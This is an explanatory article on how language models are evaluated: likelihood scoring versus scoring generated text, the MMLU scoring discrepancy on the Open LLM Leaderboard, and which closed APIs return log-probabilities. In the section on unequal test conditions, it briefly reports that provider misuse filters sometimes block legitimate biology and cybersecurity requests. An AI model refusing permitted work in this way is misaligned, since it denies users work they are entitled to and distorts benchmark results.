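# Evaluating Closed and Open Language Models by Their Generated Text

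## Scoring a model by its probabilities or by its text

Language model evaluation measures what a language model can do. A language model is a program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have had further training. To measure how well a model answers questions about law or chemistry, researchers test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and publish the share it gets right.

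A tester can decide whether a model got a question right in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the tester supplies candidate answers and compares the probabilities the model gives them. In generative evaluation, the model writes a reply and the tester marks it. Generative-only evaluation uses only the written text.

The main advantage of scoring text alone is that it works for every model that answers prompts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) and compute every probability. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives outsiders access only through an API, an interface through which a program sends prompts and gets replies, often with few probabilities or none. Scoring text also suits the many tasks that have no list of candidate answers to compare, and it evaluates what chatbot users read. However, a person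 or program has to interpret each reply before marking it, small changes in the prompt can change the score, sampling adds noise, and text leaves out information that the probabilities contain.

### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

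p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

Testers mostly work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability. It is 0 for a token that is certain and falls as the token becomes less likely, to about −0.7 for a probability of one half and −2.3 for one tenth. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as the string gets longer, so adding the logarithms is more convenient.

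Decoding turns these probabilities into text by picking one token at a time from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply unless small numerical differences between runs change it. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and raising the temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. With either method, the chosen token is added to the end of the prompt and the model runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end of the text.

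The text a model generates depends heavily on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, continued it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is instruction-tuned (further trained to answer requests), named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped. Both replies contained the fact, but the first would need trimming before it could be marked. This is one reason testers of base models have relied on probabilities.

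### Likelihood scoring, step by step

Suppose x is the question and y is one candidate answer, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation as they built it into the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing library:

1. Append y to x and run the model over the joined string. The model produces a prediction at every position, so one run covers all the tokens of y.
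2. At each position where a token of y should come next, turn the logits into log-probabilities.
3. Look up the log-probability of the token that is actually there.
4. Add these up: log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

The tester repeats this for each candidate and counts the one with the highest sum as the model's answer, without having the model generate any text. With k candidates, this takes at most k runs. It takes fewer if some candidates are a single token long, because a run for any other candidate already includes their log-probabilities.

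The usual prompt for this, called the cloze format, contains the question and the word "Answer:" but doesn't list the options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, traces the format to the 2020 evaluation of GPT-3, where OpenAI's researchers got much better results with it than with an exam-style layout. *OLMES* also points out that an option like "none of the above" makes no sense in this format, because the model scores each candidate without seeing the others.

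The raw sum is the log-probability that a reply sampled from the model would begin with exactly this string. Every extra token adds another negative number, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones, whatever their content. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a short note from the non-profit research group behind the harness, lists ways to correct this bias.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives an average per token, but the score then depends on how the model splits text. Two models could give identical probabilities to every string and still get different scores because one splits "dioxide" into two tokens and the other doesn't. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters instead removes that dependence.

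A different repair subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | u),

where u is an empty or neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" alone. The difference measures how much the question raised the probability of the answer. It costs one more run per candidate.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) makes the case for subtraction. In its example, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "whirlpool bath", which is correct, "coffee cup", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", an equally good answer that is not on the list. Because all strings share a fixed total of probability, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" could score higher. Subtracting the score each string would get regardless of the question corrects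 for rare wording. Holtzman and colleagues found that a fully neutral prompt gave erratic estimates of that score, so they used the last few words before the answer instead, such as "because" when the task is to name a cause.

In their results, though, no method was best on both OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage. With the largest GPT-3, subtraction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA to 58.0%, from 33.2% with the raw sum and 43.8% with the per-token average. On HellaSwag, subtraction did worst, with 53.5%, compared with 57.6% for the raw sum and 77.2% for the average. Gu and colleagues also found, for all 15 base models they tested, that subtraction was best on OpenBookQA and dividing by the number of characters was best on HellaSwag.

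So developers choose a method for each task. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's models of that name, divided by the number of characters on most tasks but used subtraction for OpenBookQA and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The choice is defensible, but "likelihood scoring" can therefore refer to several methods, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which one was used.

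### Scoring only the letter

Scoring answer letters instead of full answers avoids the length problem. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Each letter is one token, so the scored answers are all the same length, and a single run of the model covers the whole question.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, scored GPT-3 this way on their benchmark, MMLU, which became a standard test in the field. MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt gave the subject and up to five solved examples before the test question. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The three smaller models did about as well as guessing.

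Near-chance scores like those are hard to interpret because letter scoring requires the model both to work out the answer and to connect it with a label, and weak models can fail at the second part. Biderman and colleagues ran five base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in both formats. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% in cloze format and 26.6% with letters, while Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in cloze format and 81.3% with letters. Mixtral's lead was therefore about 19 points in cloze format and about 55 with letters. On ARC-Easy, the easier half of the same benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in cloze format and 26.5% with letters, so it clearly knew a good deal of school science that its letter score did not reflect.

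More recent results are consistent with this. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared evaluation setups by the quality of their signal, judged by whether scores rise during training, differ clearly from chance, and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For models with 2 billion parameters (weights), cloze format won 76% of its comparisons with other formats and letter format won 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Three models is a small sample, and Qian and colleagues treat the shift as only suggestive.

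They also show how much the setup as a whole can affect a ranking. Six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, were scored on the same tests under two setups. One used cloze format, raw sums and plain accuracy, and the other used letters, division by characters and the probability of the correct answer. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be a complete reversal). The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged scores across tasks, so the format alone does not explain the reversal. Still, a developer using the first setup would have chosen the training collection that ranked last under the second.

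Published scores have the same problem. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge results from leaderboards and company papers. On one leaderboard, which used cloze format, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. In Meta's own figures, which used answer letters, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

### Generative evaluation, step by step

Generative evaluation also starts with a prompt, but its form depends on the kind of model. A base model usually gets a few solved examples that show what sort of continuation the tester wants. For an instruction-tuned model, a piece of code called a chat template formats the prompt as a conversation. As Lambert describes it, the template labels each message with a role (system for standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model) and separates the messages with special marker tokens. The last marker opens the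 assistant's turn, and the model generates text from there.

The next step is decoding, in which the tester sets the temperature, a maximum length and a stopping rule, and the model generates text. Greedy decoding gives one reply per question. With sampling, a careful tester draws several replies and either averages their scores or takes a majority vote.

The model's output is a string, possibly a long one, and finding the final answer in it is called answer extraction. Testers try to make this easy by asking for a set form of words. One prompt that Lambert reproduces, from the evaluation of the Tülu 3 models on MMLU, asks for brief reasoning and then a closing sentence that gives the letter in brackets. A text pattern can then find that sentence. Other extraction rules have to handle replies in any form. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable model scores are,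 uses a rule that takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid option letter. Otherwise, the rule searches the lines from last to first for a letter standing alone. If there is none, it takes the first character anyway. Every rule of this kind makes some mistakes, which are counted as the model's errors.

The tester then compares the extracted answer with the reference answer, which is the one marked correct in the test. If the two should be identical, as with a letter or a number, a program can compare them by matching strings. If they only need to mean the same thing, testers usually use a grader model, a second language model that classifies the reply as correct or incorrect.

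Finally, the tester averages the scores. MMLU's subjects differ in size, and Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over all questions gives a result several points away from averaging over the 57 subject scores. The official script averages over all questions.

The usual scoring method has changed as models have changed. According to Lambert, likelihood scoring remains more common for pretrained models that have not yet learned the question-and-answer format, while grading the written answer is standard for models tuned to follow instructions. From late 2024, the trend toward grading written answers was strengthened by reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first token are a poor guide to a conclusion that the model will reach several hundred tokens later.

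### Why free text is hard to mark

If the reference answer is "carbon dioxide", then "CO₂", "it's carbon dioxide" and "the gas we breathe out" are all arguably right, but a program that looks for an exact match rejects all three. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem, because the same idea can be expressed in many ways. Marking free text properly would require an automatic way to tell when two sentences mean the same thing, and they write that the best tools for this "are the very models we are seeking to evaluate".

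Testers usually score generated text in one of three ways. They can restrict the possible answers so that a program can check them, by using multiple choice, forcing the output into a set format, or asking for something directly verifiable, such as code that must pass tests. They can automatically measure how close the output is to a reference answer, either by counting shared runs of words, as the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE do, or by using a grader model. Or they can pay experts to read the replies, which is slow and expensive, and experts also make mistakes.

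Likelihood scoring is only partly free of the Key Problem, even though the tester writes the candidates and has no replies to interpret. Holtzman and colleagues' bathtub example shows the same difficulty. A person reading the reply "bathtub" would accept it, but the likelihood method can't give credit for it, and also marks down the listed answer that means nearly the same. Multiple wordings are a problem for both methods, but in generative evaluation the problem is at least visible, since anyone can open the file of replies and look.

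### One question, several verdicts

The methods can give very different results. In an invented example, the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the candidate answers are oxygen and carbon dioxide (the correct answer).

In the cloze format, the model is given only the question and "Answer:". If "oxygen" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens at −1.4 and −1.0, the sums are −2.0 and −2.4, or probabilities of 13.5% and 9.1%, so "oxygen" scores higher. The averages per token are −2.0 and −1.2, so by that measure "carbon dioxide" scores higher. It also scores higher per byte, since "oxygen" has 6 bytes and "carbon dioxide" has 14.

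Subtraction also requires the log-probability of each string without the question. Carbon dioxide trails oxygen by 0.4 on the raw sum, so it comes out ahead if its log-probability after a bare "Answer:" is more than 0.4 below that of oxygen. It probably is, because "carbon dioxide" is a longer and less common phrase, but that difference reflects the model's general word use rather than its knowledge of botany.

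Now suppose the prompt lists the options, with A for oxygen and B for carbon dioxide, and the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply are 0.30 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.35 for "The", with the remaining 0.07 spread over other tokens. Letter scoring compares only A and B, so it selects A. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* rescales the letter probabilities to add up to one, which removes the probability assigned to words like "The". Here that gives 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, so the selected answer is still A.

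But with greedy decoding, the model writes "The answer is carbon dioxide" instead of an answer letter, because "The" is the most probable first token.

| Method | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide | Counted as the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.0 | −2.4 | Oxygen (wrong) |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.2 | Carbon dioxide (right) |
| Average per byte | −0.33 | −0.17 | Carbon dioxide (right) |
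| Probability of the letter | 0.30 | 0.28 | Oxygen (wrong) |
| Written reply, greedy decoding | – | – | Carbon dioxide (right) |

These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. The letter probabilities describe only the replies that would open with a letter, which make up 58% of the total under sampling. The reply the user would see opens with "The", so it is not one of them. Testers can also score that written reply differently. For example, a program that reads only the first token compares "The" with "B" and gives no marks.

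### Three versions of one test

That last case really happened. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used MMLU as one of its four tests. Users noticed that the leading model, LLaMA, had a far lower MMLU score on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the search for the cause.

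Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation. One came from the Berkeley team that had created the benchmark, and LLaMA's developers had adapted it for their paper. Another belonged to HELM, a large evaluation suite from Stanford. The third was part of EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. Their prompts differed slightly. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and put "Choices:" before the options, and both HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question. All three showed the model five solved examples first.

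The scoring differed much more. The Berkeley program compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token. HELM took the token that the model would produce and checked whether it was the right letter. In Hugging Face's illustration, the most probable next token is "Zygote", so HELM gives no credit, but the Berkeley program still does if the right letter is more probable than the other three. The January 2023 version of the harness added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each complete option, which consisted of the letter followed by the text of the answer.

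Hugging Face ran all three on eight models. The scores are the share of questions correct.

| Model | Berkeley original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
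| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower in the harness than in HELM or the Berkeley program, which explained the puzzle. It also lost first place to Falcon 40B, which led by 4 points in the harness but came third in the other two programs, 7 or 8 points behind LLaMA 65B. Falcon 7B was last of the eight models in the Berkeley program, sixth in HELM and fifth in the harness. Scores were also closer together in the harness, which raised the models that were near chance and lowered most of the strong ones.

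The Berkeley program used probabilities and HELM used the model's output, but their columns never differ by more than 2.4 points. After five examples that each ended in a single letter, these models mostly produced a letter, so the most probable letter and the token they generated were nearly always the same. The big gap is between two forms of likelihood scoring, one using the letter and the other the whole option. The agreement between Berkeley and HELM is weak evidence about long replies, or about chatbots that get a question with no examples, because it comes from short answers in a format that the prompt had just demonstrated five times.

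While Hugging Face was writing up the comparison, contributors rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the Berkeley version, and the company began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. It had reservations about the new method because limiting a model to four letters gives it a hint about what an answer looks like, which may inflate the scores of weak models, and because developers of closed models do not always expose the probabilities the method needs.

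## Why generated text allows closed and open models to be compared

To claim that one model knows more chemistry than another, a tester has to measure both in the same way. Some providers return only the text their models write, so a test meant for every model has to score text. This is the main argument for generative-only evaluation.

The premise about measurement is slightly too strong, because scores from different methods can be compared if someone knows how to convert between them. A tester could score a group of open-weight models by both likelihood and generated text, then use the usual difference to correct the scores of closed models. That would work if changing the method shifted every model's score by about the same amount. In Hugging Face's comparison, though, switching from the Berkeley program to the older harness lowered some models' MMLU scores and raised others'. Both programs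 used likelihood scoring, so that result doesn't measure the gap between likelihood and text, but it suggests that a single correction is unlikely to work for all models. Until someone finds a reliable conversion, the premise holds in practice.

The premise about text is a factual claim about APIs. One major provider that returns no probabilities is enough to make it true.

### What each provider returns

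Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed access at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that no Claude model has ever returned log-probabilities. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for the company's main API, lists what a request can contain, including a length limit, stop sequences, tools and reasoning settings. It lists no option for requesting probabilities.

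Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini and later withdrew them. In July, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that developers using Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, could get the log-probability of each token Gemini chose, along with up to 20 of the most probable alternatives. According to Hsiao, Google withdrew the feature starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in November 2025. However, developers in a forum thread titled *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did return log-probabilities until the API began rejecting the same requests. A user named J_Kvt asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply on Google's forum was that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned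 for 3.X models".

At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities and sampling settings depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, lists log-probabilities among the features that reasoning models don't support. Many of these models have a reasoning effort setting, and some accept the value "none", which turns reasoning off. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, has no "none" level and supports neither log-probabilities nor custom sampling settings. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to the rest of the family to leave out log-probabilities, temperature and top_p (a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens) unless reasoning effort is "none". Like Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't accept "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that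 they can still return log-probabilities with reasoning off.

The table combines Hsiao's survey with OpenAI's documentation for the GPT-6 models.

| Model | Released | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
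| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Apparently, with reasoning off | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | Apparently, with reasoning off | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
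| All Claude models | – | No | – |

When access to log-probabilities "depends on configuration", finding settings that work can take a lot of trial and error. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models with various combinations of parameters. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when the developer requested even two. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, more than Hsiao's survey lists, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. In a separate thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user found that the log-probabilities came back empty whenever the request also required the reply to follow a fixed structure.

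Google's reply and OpenAI's guide give no reason for the restrictions. A likely reason is that probabilities make a model easier to copy, because a rival can train on the whole distribution instead of one chosen token.

The premise about text is true as of late 2026, and Anthropic's restrictions alone would be enough to make it true. Such restrictions already limit what researchers can study. Hsiao tested 18 models, but could run a comparison method that needs log-probabilities on only four of the closed ones, all from OpenAI. This is one reason Hsiao recommends asking models to state their confidence in words instead.

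### Why partial access is not enough

Likelihood scoring needs the probability of text the tester supplies. The APIs of some closed models return probabilities, but only for text the model wrote.

Suppose the prompt is x and the model writes the tokens g₁, g₂ and so on. At position i, the API returns log p(gᵢ | x, g₁ … gᵢ₋₁) and the log-probabilities of a few alternatives to gᵢ. To score a candidate answer y, the tester needs log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) at every position. Both probabilities depend only on the prompt at the first position, but after that they depend on different text unless the model writes the candidate itself. For example, if the candidate is "carbon dioxide" and the model's reply starts with "The", the API may list "carbon" as an alternative first token, but it won't return the probability of "dioxide" after "carbon" because the model didn't start its reply with "carbon".

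That leaves methods that use only one position, such as letter scoring. Dong, for example, had a model classify "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral, using a setting that restricted its output to those three words. The log-probabilities were −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. This works because each label is a single token and the model can't begin with anything else.

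Without such a restriction, the number of alternatives affects whether the tester can score an answer. Any token missing from the list is less probable than every token on it, so if at least one answer letter is on the list, the tester knows which letter ranks highest, even though the exact probabilities of the missing letters remain unknown. But a chat model may be more likely to open with "The", "Based", "To", "Looking" or "This" than with a letter. With only five alternatives, those words could fill the list and leave no letter to score. OpenAI's cut from 20 alternatives to five makes this more likely.

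A tester can get around the problem slowly if the API also allows prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. The tester could prefill "carbon", request one more token, and look for "dioxide" among the alternatives returned. This takes about one request per token of every candidate, and fails whenever the token isn't among those alternatives. The provider must also offer both prefilling and log-probabilities, and Anthropic used to offer prefilling without log-probabilities.

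GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default. A tester who sets the effort to "none" to get log-probabilities is therefore measuring a configuration that is likely weaker and that most developers probably don't use.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how relying on token probabilities can limit comparisons between open and closed models. The paper tests whether AI agents base their actions on evidence they have no authority to trust, such as an outdated address in an email task. Each task has a fixed target string, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of a message, and a score for how strongly the model supports it. The score adds up log q − log(1 − q) over the tokens of the target, where q is the probability of each token given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The paper calculates it for 256 prompts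 per task, which cover every combination of including or leaving out eight pieces of evidence. This was possible for open-weight models from Qwen, Mistral and Meta. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the paper used a forced-choice question instead, which distinguished high from low support only in GPT-4o mini.

### A benchmark that used both methods

Some benchmarks use likelihood scoring where possible and generated text otherwise. *BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) contains 74,166 questions from Indian government and professional exams, about 71% in English and the rest in Hindi. The questions cover agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. Devane and colleagues scored open models by likelihood, using the raw sum, in EleutherAI's harness. They queried closed models, and what they call large-scale proprietary ones, through APIs, asked for replies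 in JSON (a structured text format) and extracted the answers. They say this makes the comparison systematic and consistent across open and proprietary systems.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, with the average over the four subjects.

| Model | Ayurveda | Finance | Agriculture | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 58.2 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
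| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 55.0 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 66.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.8 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.0 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 47.5 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 61.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 38.0 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 48.1 | 44.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3 | 35.7 | 44.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Devane and colleagues compare gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, and attribute the larger model's lead of 16 to 35 points to its size. Their description of the method would put gpt-oss-20b in the likelihood group. It is less clear about gpt-oss-120b, because limited computing power was one of their reasons for using APIs, and this model may have been too large for them to run. If they did test it through an API, its lead reflects both its size and the different method, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

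The scoring method could have a large effect, since a change of format alone moved Mixtral-8x7B's score on ARC-Challenge by about 25 points. There are also hints in the BhashaBench results that likelihood scoring lowered some models' scores. The small gpt-oss model is a reasoning model, but likelihood scoring gives it no chance to reason. It scored 9 points lower on average than the base version of Gemma 2 9B, a model less than half its size. Gemma 2 27B scored 8.5 points lower with instruction tuning than without. The tuned model may do worse when it has to continue text instead of answering in a chat, which seems more likely than tuning having erased so much knowledge of law and farming. But this evidence is only suggestive, because instruction tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same benchmark by nearly 4 points.

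Comparisons within one group are safer because the models were scored the same way. This holds for two small models that both went through the harness, even if the harness has faults. To compare across the groups, a tester could give the open models the same JSON prompt as GPT-4o. Scoring a few open models both ways would also show how much the method affects scores on these questions.

### How evaluation tools handle the two modes

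This kind of mixing is easy to do by accident, because the common tools support both modes. In EleutherAI's harness, each task uses one of three main types of request. A "loglikelihood" request gets the log-probability of a given string after a given prompt, and a multiple-choice task makes one such request for every option. A "loglikelihood_rolling" request gets the log-probability of a whole document. A "generate_until" request has the model generate text until it reaches a stopping point. A chat API that returns only text can handle only the last type, so testing a closed model on MMLU through such an API requires a generative version of the task, with its own prompt and answer extraction. A table may then list scores from both versions under the heading "MMLU".

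OpenCompass, a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts the choice in the names of its configuration files. Files marked "gen" have the model write an answer. Files marked "ppl" have the toolkit insert each option into the prompt and pick the one with the lowest perplexity, which is the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, is designed around generated text. A task in Inspect consists of a set of questions, a solver that gets a reply from the model, and a scorer that marks the reply by matching text or using a grader model. The same task can therefore run on both closed and open models. Inspect can also request log-probabilities from providers that return them, but an ordinary task doesn't need them.

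Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, prefer likelihood scoring to generated text wherever it is available, because it is deterministic and takes little compute. Their protocol specifies a mode for each test, which matters because a tester who chose the mode separately for each model would end up with the same split as BhashaBench. Keeping to a single mode per test, however, means leaving some closed models out of the likelihood tests.

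### The same interface, but different conditions

A critic can still object that scores of generated text are not comparable, because sending every model the same prompt doesn't put them under the same conditions.

Reasoning is the most obvious difference. Microsoft's documentation includes a GPT-5 reply of 2,919 tokens, 1,792 of which were reasoning that the API didn't return. A model without hidden reasoning would have to do any such work in the visible reply. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, whereas the same request to Opus 4.8 runs without reasoning. A tester who changes only the model name would therefore change both the model and whether it reasons.

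Leaving every setting at its default doesn't make the test fair either. The default reasoning effort is "high" for Claude Opus 5, "medium" for GPT-6.1 Sol and "none" for GPT-5.1. Setting every model to "high" is not much better, since each company defines that level for itself. Anthropic changed the number of tokens each level corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to retest the levels.

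Length limits affect models unequally too. On Anthropic's API, the limit covers reasoning and reply together, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for the two highest effort levels. Microsoft's documentation includes a GPT-5 response that used 1,792 tokens for reasoning and 1,127 for the visible reply. A limit of 2,000 tokens would have left only 208 for the reply, so a tester would have received a fragment and probably marked it wrong. The same limit can also allow different amounts of text, because Claude models from Opus 4.7 on split text differently from earlier ones and can need up to 35% more tokens for the same passage.

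Testers can also no longer standardize some sampling settings across models. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, a request returns an error if it sets temperature, top_p or top_k (which restricts sampling to the k most probable tokens) to anything but the default. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support custom temperature or top_p either. Testers therefore can't use greedy decoding on every model and have to accept the provider's sampling settings on these. Anthropic points out that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical replies, so the loss is smaller than it looks, and averaging over repeated runs can reduce the noise.

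The newer Claude models also reject prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the start of the model's answer. In an example still in Anthropic's API reference, the question asks for the Greek name for the sun and lists Sol, Helios and Sun as options A, B and C. The developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (", and the model continues with "B)". Testers liked this because the prefilled words make the model very likely to give a letter next, so the first character is the answer. Anthropic now recommends structured outputs or instructions in the prompt instead. An open-weight model on the tester's own computer still accepts prefilled text, so a tester who prefills its replies gives it help that the newer Claude models can't get.

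Refusals also make scores unequal. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 guidance that its filters for misuse in cybersecurity and biology sometimes block legitimate requests. A biology benchmark could therefore count a blocked reply as wrong even if the model could have answered correctly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such an external filter. Developers using Claude Opus 5 can have another model answer the requests it refuses, but the final score then partly reflects the other model's answers.

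The model behind a name can change as well. OpenAI's changelog says "chat-latest" points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and records updates to it in June, August and October 2026. Two people who tested "chat-latest" in July and November therefore tested different models. Fixed versions are safer, but their behavior can change too. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and recommended that developers rerun their evaluations. Image scores published in those three days were affected by the bug. OpenAI announced both kinds of change, but a provider could make one without saying so, and outsiders could detect it only from the model's replies.

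Open-weight models have a related problem when a tester rents access to them instead of running them. Many companies host the same weights, and a host can store them at lower numerical precision to save memory, format the conversation differently, allow shorter replies or use different sampling defaults. Any of these can change the text, so the tester needs to know the host and its settings, as well as the model's name, to fully identify what was measured.

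### Publishing settings and matching budgets

Defenders of generative-only evaluation can answer that these differences are reasons to control and report the conditions. Most of them, including filters, updates and lower numerical precision, would also affect likelihood scoring through an API, so the objection gives no reason to prefer probabilities for closed models.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 closed and open models, using only the models' replies. They used standardized inference settings and published their data, configurations and scoring programs. They also used separate grader models to distinguish real refusals from replies that merely ignored the instructions. They left the providers' content filters on because "that is what users encounter", although API results can differ from what people see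 in a chatbot. A score therefore describes the service as a developer would get it, including the filters. Measuring what the weights alone can do would require a different test.

Publishing the replies helps even more than publishing the settings. Other researchers can then count the replies that were cut off at the length limit, separate refusals from mistakes, and rescore the answers with a different rule. The published record will still be incomplete for reasoning models. Claude models from Opus 4.7 on omit their reasoning by default and return a summary only on request, and Microsoft warns that attempts to extract the raw reasoning by other means may violate its policies.

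Testers can also try to match budgets, for instance by giving every model the same number of tokens per question, including reasoning. But as the Claude example shows, a token doesn't hold the same amount of text in every model, and a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. Matching the cost in dollars avoids some of this but makes the result depend on prices. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, a fixed dollar budget would have bought five times as many tokens from the same model. A better option is to run each model at several effort levels and report accuracy together with tokens and cost. Readers can then compare models at whichever budget matters to them, but the tester has to pay for several times as many runs.

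However thorough, reporting doesn't let an outsider check what a provider ran on its own servers, and it doesn't keep a closed model available. A researcher with saved weights and settings can repeat a test of an open-weight model years later, but once a provider retires a closed model, only the text that testers saved remains.

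## Tasks that have no fixed list of answers

Scoring generated text is useful even when testers have access to a model's probabilities. Many tasks people use models for, such as worked calculations, computer programs, reports and long jobs with software tools, have no short list of possible answers whose likelihoods testers could compare. A tester could write one good summary of a contract and measure its probability, but a low probability may only mean that the model assigns more probability to other good summaries.

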